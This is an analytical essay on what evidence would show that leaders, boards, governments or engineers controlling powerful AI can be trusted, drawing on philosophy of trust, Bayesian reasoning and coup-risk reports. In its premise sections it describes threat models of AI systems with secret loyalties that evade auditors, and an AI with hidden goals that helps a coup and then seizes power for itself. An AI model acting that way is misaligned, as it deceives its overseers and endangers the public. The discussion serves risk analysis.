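# Evidence standards for judging whether controllers of powerful AI can be trusted

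## What it means to trust someone with powerful AI

A controller of powerful AI is a person or organisation that can decide how it is used. Powerful AI means AI that outperforms top human experts in most of the work that matters for gaining or keeping power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. People often claim that some company, leader or government deserves to be trusted with this control, and others often flatly deny it. Judging either claim requires some vocabulary, mostly from philosophy, and a rule for weighing evidence.

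### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude one party takes towards another, while trustworthiness is a property the other party has or lacks regardless of what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes them because they often fail to match. For example, a person can have good evidence for trusting someone who turns out to be a cheat.

Attitudes are easier to measure than trustworthiness. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. The philosopher Onora O'Neill cites these figures in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on audit, to show how little such polls establish about trustworthiness. The respondents reported an attitude to a whole profession, which need not be based on evidence. Bernie Madoff's clients trusted him for almost two decades while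 he conned them out of billions. Some British and German parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. So a survey showing that the public trusts an AI company is, at best, very indirect evidence that the company is trustworthy.

Trust also differs from reliance. Trusting people means accepting being vulnerable to them, and past some point, the more you monitor and constrain them, the less you are trusting them. According to the philosopher Annette Baier, trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock fails to ring. A country could therefore let a company's leaders run a powerful system without trusting them, if it had strong enough means of stopping them.

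Distrust is different from a lack of trust. A person can have neither trust nor distrust, and that is probably the right starting point for most outsiders judging most AI companies. Withholding trust from a chief executive for lack of evidence is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

### Trusted to do what?

O'Neill says in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that when people are asked whether they trust elementary school teachers, a sensible reply is "To do what?" O'Neill trusts one teacher to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. The political scientist Russell Hardin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same point by describing trust as generally a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X".

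People often argue publicly about whether AI leaders can be trusted without specifying what the leaders would be trusted to do. In the Lawfare podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed a New Yorker article about OpenAI's chief executive, with the question "Can He Be Trusted?" in its title. That question can't be answered until someone specifies what he is being trusted to do. He might be trusted to report safety test results truthfully, protect a model from thieves, refuse a president who wants to use the model against political opponents, or give up control when a court orders it. A leader could do well on some of these and badly on others. Candour about test results, for example, is only weak evidence of what the same leader would do with a chance at political power.

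Calling someone "untrustworthy" conveys little for the same reason. It could mean that they break minor commitments or that they would stage a coup. The charge also needs a standard of comparison, since being less honest than a rival company is different from being less honest than anyone with this much power ought to be.

The formula also requires specifying A, the party who trusts. Investors may count on a chief executive to release a product while the public counts on the same person to hold it back. The philosopher Karen Jones uses conflicts of this kind to argue that honoring one party's trust can require failing another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Jones has also objected that the three-part formula misses "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. The objection may well be right about trust in general, but deciding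 who should hold a particular power requires the formula, because a general sense of security doesn't help in choosing between possible holders.

### Who the controllers are

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, argues that the greatest risk comes from leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most advanced systems), heads of state and military officials. A chief executive could demand exclusive access to the newest system, citing security or productivity. One who had replaced most employees with AI systems could also order those systems to make the next generation loyal to the chief executive without any other human knowing.

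Some people in the industry share part of this worry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. His reasons were that these companies control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

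A board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive, so it is also a controller, at least formally. OpenAI's founders gave their nonprofit's board an unusual duty to put the safety of humanity ahead of the company's success, according to the New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz excerpted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*.

A head of state can control a model without owning it. In one scenario that Forethought describes, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody makes clear which comes first, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances.

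Staff with access to the model itself are easy to overlook. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but an engineer who can reach a copy without those guardrails can get help that ordinary customers would be refused. Forethought recommends security against unauthorised access of this kind, including by senior executives. What a controller must be trusted to do depends on their role. An engineer might have to be trusted to leave the unguarded copy alone, and a board to act on bad news about a chief executive who has made the company rich.

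### Honesty, competence and reliability

*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a British Academy briefing on business, presents O'Neill's view that trustworthiness consists of honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability in both. Trustworthiness in this sense always concerns a specified matter, and a person can have it even if nobody trusts them.

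Honesty, competence and reliability cannot substitute for one another. O'Neill has friends who are honest and competent but too forgetful to post a letter, and others who overestimate their own competence. An executive who overestimates their competence could sincerely believe in a security system that does not work and lose a model to thieves, just as a corrupt executive could sell it. O'Neill also jokes that she has few friends who are competent, reliable and extremely dishonest, or at least that she hasn't spotted any. As she explains in the audit lecture, untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, because a false promise does not work if anyone can detect it.

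O'Neill argues that individual choice combined with law and regulation is not enough for organisations. Much depends on whether the institution has a culture in which people check whether others are meeting its standards and challenge them when they are not. O'Neill also expects little from transparency alone, because it only puts material in the public domain, and outsiders with less time or knowledge often cannot understand or assess that material. A company could publish all its safety test results and leave most readers no better able to judge the company.

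Philosophers disagree over whether being trustworthy requires a particular motive. Katherine Hawley holds that keeping one's commitments is enough, whatever the reason, and Margaret Urban Walker accepts even fear of penalties as a trustworthy person's motive. Baier required goodwill. In her audit lecture, O'Neill lists motivation with honesty, reliability and competence as things to look for evidence of. The dispute seldom matters much in ordinary business, since a firm that behaves well from fear of its regulator serves its customers about as well as one that acts on principle. It could matter a good deal with powerful AI, because a controller might gain the means to escape the penalties, and one who had behaved well out of fear of them would then have no reason to continue.

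### Judging experts and judging controllers

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five possible sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A citizen judging a controller of powerful AI is a novice in much the same way, but has to predict what the controller will do rather than decide which expert is right. The controller may also be working hard to look trustworthy.

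Arguments are better evidence of expertise than of honesty. Goldman thinks a novice who cannot follow the technical premises may still learn something about the debaters' expertise from how a debate goes, for instance when one side answers every objection and the other answers none. This can support the view that a chief executive understands AI risk, but not that the chief executive is honest. Goldman also warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and a controller with a highly persuasive AI system would have the best coaching available.

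Credentials are also limited as evidence that someone can be trusted with powerful AI. They work in other fields because practitioners know what competence looks like and can test trainees for it. No one has comparable experience with people who have controlled powerful AI, so no such credential exists. Third parties can still examine a person's past or a company's claims, but how reliable their appraisals are depends on their access and independence. Agreement among a controller's colleagues is even weaker evidence if they all got their opinion from the same source.

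Evidence about interests also applies well to controllers of powerful AI. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. For Goldman's novice, bias in one expert is a reason to prefer the other. But nearly all controllers have money or power at stake, so evidence of bias is less a reason to prefer one of them than a reason to give less weight to what any of them says about itself.

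Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best source of evidence about who is an expert. Ordinary people cannot check a prediction of an eclipse a century ahead when it is made, but anyone outside on the day can see whether the sun goes dark, and a person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something. Outsiders can often check afterwards whether a company kept its promises, too. But kept promises are weaker evidence of honesty than technical successes are of expertise. Nobody lands a spacecraft on the moon by a lucky guess, because there are too many ways to be wrong, while a dishonest leader can keep promises too. The conduct that matters most is how someone behaves with enough power to escape punishment, and outsiders can observe that only once the person has such power.

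### How much a piece of evidence counts

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change that new evidence should make. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that a controller is trustworthy divided by the chance that they are not, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 90% chance is 9 to 1. The starting odds, before anyone examines the controller, come from the base rate, which is the share of untrustworthy people in the group. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the controller is trustworthy than if they are not.

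Suppose that 95% of trustworthy leaders would keep a given promise, and that 80% of untrustworthy ones would too, because breaking it would harm their interests. Keeping the promise then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.19, in favor of trustworthiness. Breaking it has a ratio of 5/20, or 4 to 1 against trustworthiness.

| Base rate of untrustworthy leaders | Chance of trustworthiness beforehand | After a kept promise | After a broken promise |
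| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 23% | 6% |

The percentages in the example are invented, but the difference in strength between the evidence from kept and broken promises does not depend on the exact figures. If 80% of untrustworthy leaders keep a promise, the likelihood ratio for keeping it is at most 1.25, even if every trustworthy leader keeps it. It is harder to say whether a run of kept promises adds up to much, because the same incentive may explain all of them. A broken promise is stronger evidence, but it is not proof. In the example's group with a 10% base rate of untrustworthiness, a leader who breaks a promise is still more likely than not to be trustworthy.

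Better evidence would be something that trustworthy controllers do and untrustworthy ones mostly avoid. O'Neill gives the example of a shop that refunds returned socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers, which O'Neill calls very good evidence of trustworthiness. The offer has a high likelihood ratio because a shop selling bad socks would lose money on it. A controller could make itself similarly vulnerable by giving outsiders real power to stop it.

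Goldman used the same arithmetic to show that agreement sometimes adds nothing. Say that one executive vouches for the boss, and then a colleague does too. The ratio for both statements together is the ratio for the executive's statement multiplied by

P(colleague vouches | executive vouches, boss trustworthy) / P(colleague vouches | executive vouches, boss untrustworthy)

If the colleague is equally likely to follow the executive's lead whether or not the executive is trustworthy, this fraction equals 1 and the colleague's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if the colleague follows the executive only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. A hundred signatures on a letter of support may therefore be no stronger evidence than one, or far stronger, depending on how the signers formed their opinions.

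People can accept all of this and still disagree about who should control powerful AI. Some would give power to people whose character and record show they can be trusted. Others would rely on checks, meaning rules and bodies that can stop, remove or punish a controller without the controller's consent. Still others think nobody can meet the standard, because any evidence we could gather would leave too much risk.

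## What must be shown first about future AI

Asking for unusually strong evidence that a controller is trustworthy makes sense only if the controller will have unusual power. The argument that it will has five premises:

1. AI will give its controllers far more power than any company or government has now.
2. It will do what they want.
3. Few people will hold it.
4. Present checks will weaken, because they depend on leaders needing other people's cooperation.
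5. Misuse would be hard to reverse.

These five premises are easy to confuse with more familiar claims about AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a popular outlook on which AI will soon automate its own improvement, quickly become far more capable than people, and transform the world shortly afterwards. Someone could accept all of this and still think the AI will not obey its owners, or that many rival groups will have it. The outlook also includes rapid progress, which the five premises do not require. Slower progress would allow more time to prepare, but controllers could end up with just as much power.

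### Whether AI will give its controllers far more power

The argument for the first premise starts from the size of an AI workforce. Forethought estimates that if AI systems come to use computation as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each would work around the clock and might do a month's thinking in a day. A company could then put far more labour into weapons research, hacking and strategic planning than the whole world does now. Turning that labour into power would still require physical work, such as building the weapons. But Forethought expects robots to take over physical work too, and cites a rough estimate that the cost of operating a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to below $1.

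Some forecasters think AI with the necessary abilities is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would count as powerful. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

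The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of this much AI-driven acceleration by November was less than 4%. The methods the forecasters tried afterwards gave arrival dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they could not establish why their model had been so wrong.

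Other people moved their forecasts in the same month, but Goldman's warning about witnesses who share a source applies to them, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) relies partly on progress in mathematics and partly on the same METR report. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot fully check that report, because Anthropic redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence.

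The record of past forecasts gives some reason to take the new ones seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median guess was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

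Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, and others have been too fast. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The AI Futures Project has also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the real pace at about 65% of that in the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised this to about 75%. The group's dates also move a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Such shifts are a reason not to rely heavily on any particular year, though the recent ones have mostly been towards earlier dates.

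The subject of these forecasts matters more for trust. Most of them concerned test scores and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So AI has improved faster than almost anyone expected, while the economy has changed little.

The main argument against the first premise explains this gap. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did. They expect this to take decades, because companies have to turn a new method into products and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Self-driving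 cars took more than two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars learn by crashing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People have always gained power through tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people using AI to keep control of it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This contradicts Forethought, which expects strategic planning and persuasion to be among the abilities that help someone seize power. Tests of either prediction would therefore be better evidence on the first premise than another mathematics result.

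Some recent evidence supports their caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as those AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, without becoming dramatically different in kind.

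Narayanan has since said, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a September note about a chart of Anthropic's progress in automating its research, he argued that such a break is not close. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and deliver only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He also thinks this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, and that control could break if self-improvement became fully closed-loop.

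In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They had misuse such as hacking in mind, but a chief executive with private access to a superhuman hacking system would not have to wait either. So although slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon transform the economy, it is a weaker reason to think a controller could not misuse AI.

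If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a controller of AI will be about as powerful as the head of any other very large company. Ordinary corporate accountability through boards, courts, regulators and competitors would then be enough. These often work badly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect familiar harms such as inequality. But nobody would have to prove that a controller of AI would resist a chance to rule the country, just as nobody has to prove this about the head of an electricity company.

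### Whether it will do what they want

A controller gains power from AI only if the AI obeys, and progress in making AI follow instructions helps a bad controller as much as a good one. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI obey, and leaders have personal ones. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers want to put ethical as well as legal constraints on an AI system that replaces senior staff. Management successfully argues that this would harm productivity, so the system follows any legal instruction, however unethical. The scenario doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup.

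Anthony Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* (2025) rejects the premise, arguing that superintelligent AI would absorb power rather than grant it. A person nominally in charge of a system that thinks much faster and understands much more would have to rely on it to explain the situation and the options. At some point, they would be approving decisions they could not evaluate. If so, a company racing to build such a system would end up giving power away, and its chief executive would lose control whether honest or corrupt.

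Several people who expect very capable AI soon share at least part of this worry. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make its goals match what its developers intend). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. In a statement quoted by Narayanan, OpenAI warned that careless self-improvement could make people lose practical control over AI development, though it said fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet. These are judgements about systems that nobody has built, and good behaviour by weaker systems would not refute them.

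The premise could also hold for a while and then fail. Forethought points out that an AI system with hidden goals of its own might help someone stage a coup, then later seize power for itself. In that case, the controller's intentions would matter at first, even if they stopped mattering once the AI took power.

If AI will not obey its controllers at all, how they would use power matters much less. Their character still matters because they must test the system honestly, report bad results, and stop when it is not safe to continue. A well-meaning chief executive who wrongly believed the system was under control could be as dangerous as a would-be dictator. Evidence of competence and candour would then matter more than evidence of restraint in using power.

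### Whether few people will hold it

In their Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors for coups: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI abilities that help in seizing power. The third premise concerns exclusive access, which they expect to arise both between AI projects and within them.

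Cost is the main reason powerful AI could be concentrated in a few projects. One forecast is that the most expensive training run will cost more than $1 billion by early 2027, which few organisations can afford. The first project to automate its research might also pull far ahead of the others. A government might merge the leading projects into one to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states.

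Many employees in an AI project now use the newest models because their research requires it. Once AI does the research, senior leaders may be the only people with access. Safety rules could also restrict access to senior leaders, since a company has good reason to keep most staff away from a system that can design weapons but may find it hard to refuse the chief executive. Leaders might also conceal what their models can do. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

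The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores the possibility of a similar outcome on a larger scale, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, and also thinks it possible that AI will bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

However, competitors have stayed close behind the leaders. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their second Knight First Amendment Institute essay that publicly available AI, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run, is at most a few months behind the best. If that continues, no company will have powerful AI to itself for long.

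How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of progress. If the whole field moved at twice its historical pace, a six-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old rate, and more if progress sped up further. Nobody knows how large a lead would let one group overpower the rest. Theft could shorten the lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. But that would give the system to a second small group, not to everyone.

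The evidence for concentration between companies is therefore mixed. Concentration inside them is harder to judge, because the companies largely decide what outsiders see.

If the premise fails and many groups have similar systems, those groups can keep each other in check. Forethought agrees that a small group would then find it hard to take over a country. The character of any one chief executive would matter less. The public would have more reason to worry about terrorists and criminals using the technology, and vetting company leaders would not help with that.

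### Whether present checks will weaken

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and these people can refuse to cooperate. According to Forethought, military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader who could replace these people with AI would no longer have to persuade them.

The replacement could happen openly. Forethought imagines a popular president who puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize presidential directives, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let the president proceed. Part of the difficulty is that presidents have legitimate authority, and it is hard to specify what an AI system should do when two authorities disagree about what the law allows. A war or a pandemic would leave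 less time to work this out.

Secret loyalty is the other way AI could weaken the checks. A secretly loyal system would appear to serve an institution while serving one person. Forethought judged in 2025 that building this into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it would take a lot of technical work. The need for people to cooperate in that work is itself a check, and it would weaken if AI did the work instead. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty if their own AI was weaker than the company's, or if the company gave them too little access.

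The three risk factors make each other worse. An obedient AI workforce could build the secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best AI would help the leader hide them. Forethought thinks that none of this is inevitable and that rules, audits and shared access could greatly reduce the risk.

There are good reasons to doubt that the checks will weaken soon. Organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and armies are a clear example. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to consist increasingly of controlling AI. AI might even strengthen the checks, since a system trained to refuse illegal orders would have no career or family to fear for. Forethought agrees that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. But it notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces could not intervene, so the danger could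 arise before an army was fully automated.

The best evidence so far comes from AI companies. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code it merged, according to Salvaggio. But the highest level of automation in the chart that Narayanan discussed in September was still at 0%. So Anthropic's leaders still need their staff, but for less of the work. This makes weaker checks inside AI companies plausible within a few years, but it is little evidence about armies or civil services.

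If leaders still need the help of thousands of people, those people's willingness to refuse will protect the public even from a bad leader. Judging the chief executive would then matter less than finding out whether engineers and officers would disobey, and whether they would know what they were being asked to help with.

### Whether misuse would be hard to reverse

Bad rulers lose power when their allies desert them, when the population stops cooperating, or when they die. Forethought argues that AI could remove the first two dangers by replacing both allies and workers. AI could also keep pursuing a ruler's goals long after the ruler's death. If the ruler's country were far ahead in AI, other countries might also be unable to resist.

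History offers some grounds for optimism. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention describes how the early internet let 15-year-olds take down leading websites. Companies responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Court rulings and executive action also eventually undid the US government's restrictions on encryption software.

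These recoveries depended on defenders who had the means to respond and on a government that obeyed its courts. They show that societies can recover from misuse while their checks work. If the checks had already failed, there might be nobody able to start the recovery. The fifth premise is therefore quite likely if the fourth is true and much less likely if the fourth is false. No event in 2025 or 2026 tests the fifth premise directly, because nobody has yet had the kind of power it concerns.

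If misuse turns out to be reversible, society can treat controllers of AI as it treats most people in responsible jobs. It can give them power provisionally, watch what they do, and take the power back if they abuse it. Mistakes would still do serious harm, but limited evidence at the start would be acceptable because better evidence would come later.

### How the premises combine

An argument that needs five premises is weaker than any one of them. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. Small differences in confidence have large effects:

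| Chance of each premise | Chance of all five, if independent |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

But the premises are not independent, so the correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. Five premises with an 80% chance each could have a joint probability anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how they are related.

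Some of the relations between the premises raise the joint probability. AI that speeds up its own development could widen the leader's lead, AI that can do most jobs would make it easier to replace people who might refuse, and weaker checks would make misuse harder to undo. But more capable AI is probably less likely to obey, because the argument of *Control Inversion* gets stronger as capability increases. Suppose the first premise has an 80% chance, and each of the last three has a 90% chance given the ones before it. If AI that powerful has an 80% chance of obeying, the joint probability is about 47%. If it has only a 50% chance, the joint probability is about 29%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the joint probability depends on whether powerful AI would obey.

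The joint probability of the five premises differs from the chance of a disaster because a controller would still have to misuse the power, and because some disasters do not need all five premises. Forethought thinks there would be a serious risk of coups even with several equally capable companies, and AI that escaped everyone's control would be a different kind of disaster.

Even a modest chance that all five premises are true can justify a demanding standard of evidence, because the loss would be so large. Suppose that chance is 10%, and that a given controller would be 5% likely to seize power if the premises were true. The chance of an irreversible seizure of power is then 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Few people would knowingly accept that risk for their own country. If the premises are only half as likely, the risk falls to 1 in 400, which is still high.

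Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the first Knight First Amendment Institute essay that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is a serious objection to banning models or putting all AI development under one government project, which could itself concentrate power. It is a weaker objection to requiring controllers to provide good evidence that they can be trusted. That requirement would do far less harm if the premises turned out to be false, and if they are true, controllers have to provide the evidence before they are powerful enough to refuse.

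## The case for judging the people in charge

One way to get that evidence is to examine the people themselves. On this view, who controls powerful AI matters more than the rules they work under, so the public should focus mostly on choosing controllers with good character and judgement. Few people who hold this view want to abolish checks. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist 57* (1788) that a constitution should first find wise and virtuous rulers and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. Those who stress character think the precautions will not work for long unless the rulers are well chosen.

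### Rules run out

Nobody can write rules that cover every case. Aristotle argued in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that when a law fails because it is too general, someone should correct it by asking what the lawmaker would have said about the case. John Locke argued similarly in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that legislatures are too large and slow to deal with emergencies, so the executive needs some freedom to act for the public good without a law, and occasionally against one. One of his examples is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

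An AI company could face many decisions of this kind. Kokotajlo (2025) lists some of them in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Should the AI follow its official instructions even if the company's leaders have become corrupt, or should it report those leaders? Whose side should it take if the government and the company disagree? Should the company rebuild a system so that people can monitor its thinking, if this would take a lot of time and money and make the system weaker? A company could write rules for some of these cases in advance, but it is hard to write one for how much evidence of hidden goals should stop a project.

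Kokotajlo expects a very small group to make these decisions, because secrecy will keep most experts out. He compares this group to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, some of whom worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. He expects arguments about AI with similar stakes, but based on fewer calculations and more speculation.

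In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2008) describes a model in which voters pick a representative who already wants what they want, and then spend relatively little effort on monitoring and punishment. This is efficient when future decisions are unpredictable, the representative is hard to monitor, and the job requires flexibility. All three conditions fit the leader of an AI company. But the model also requires that the representative share the voters' goals and have a verifiable reputation for honesty and competence, and people dispute whether AI leaders meet these requirements. Efficiency also matters less when one bad choice could be irreversible.

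Locke saw a further danger in giving discretion even to good rulers. The English let their best princes act outside the law, and later princes claimed the same powers as a right. Locke therefore endorsed the saying that good princes' reigns were the most dangerous to their people's liberties. Similarly, an honest chief executive might get exclusive access to the newest model for a good reason and then leave that access to a worse successor. So the need for discretion is a good reason to care about a leader's judgement, but it doesn't justify letting the leader use that discretion without anyone being able to object afterwards.

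### Someone has to run the checks

The second argument is that checks do not replace character, because people have to run them. Economists sometimes call a set of rules self-enforcing if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) objected that this definition covers only legal strategies. A player might do better by breaking the rules, so someone has to enforce them. But the enforcer could also cheat and would need a second enforcer, who would need a third, and so on.

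Hurwicz's most important way out of the regress was the "intervenor", a person whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who has enough power or public respect to discourage it in the guardians below. He thought such people might be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them. The regress can then stop at the first honest person with enough authority. For example, a safety board that can block the release of a model is useful only if its members would block a release worth billions of dollars.

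Building the rules into the AI doesn't avoid the problem. According to one reply to Kokotajlo's post, developers who make an AI loyal to humanity because they are nice have just as much power as developers who make it loyal to themselves and then behave nicely. In both cases, the outcome depends on what a few people choose to put into the system.

This is a strong argument against the view that good rules make character irrelevant, but a much weaker one for concentrating on the person at the top. Hurwicz thought that elections help with enforcement even without intervenors, and that some enforcement needs no guardian at all, such as a device that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. In *James Madison in the Virginia Convention*, a speech from June 1788, Madison said that no form of government could keep people free if they had no virtue, but he relied on the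 virtue of the voters rather than that of the rulers they chose. In *The Federalist 57*, he listed the gratitude, pride and ambition that would tie representatives to the public, then said that these would be insufficient without frequent elections.

We can be more confident that a large group includes some honest people than that any one person is honest. Suppose five officials can each stop an abuse, and each has an independent 50% chance of being willing to do so. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Few people could be that confident about a single chief executive. The calculation fails if the chief executive appoints all five, because their willingness is no longer independent.

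### What colleagues see

The third argument is that people who work with a leader every day see evidence that auditors don't. Auditors learn what they ask about and what the company has written down. Colleagues also see how the leader treats someone who brings bad news, and whether the leader tells the board and the staff the same thing. Leaders make many of these choices without expecting outsiders to find out, so the choices may distinguish honest leaders from dishonest ones better than a kept public promise does.

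The colleagues who know the most about a leader often have jobs and shares that depend on that leader. A manipulative leader will also work hardest to win over the people whose opinions matter. Accounts of specific incidents, particularly from junior staff and people who have left, are therefore better evidence than general praise from senior colleagues.

### Herd's argument that most people would rule well

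Nothing so far implies that the typical controller would be good. The boldest defender of that claim is Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he argues that most people would act well if they had secure and nearly absolute power through an obedient superintelligence. He developed the argument in a debate with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, who thinks such a ruler would probably be terrible. They exchanged about ten rounds of private drafts over a month and still disagreed at the end.

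Herd first claims that powerful people have mostly been cruel for practical reasons. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber. Russian nobles lived off their serfs and would have become poor if they had freed them. Many other deaths under dictators came from incompetence and false reports. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years, and later killed himself in disgrace. This step of the argument has the most evidence, but the evidence consists of examples Herd selected. He also says he learned everything he knows about late Russian serfdom by asking AI models.

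One commenter called this wishful thinking. Most people have desires that they could satisfy by hurting someone, and the commenter thinks good people differ from evil ones in whether they do it. On this view, rulers who tortured people for profit were evil. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could outproduce everyone else, and that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism. The commenter seems right about the characters of past rulers, who cared very little about their victims. Herd's argument works only if caring very little would be enough to make a ruler treat people well once profit no longer mattered.

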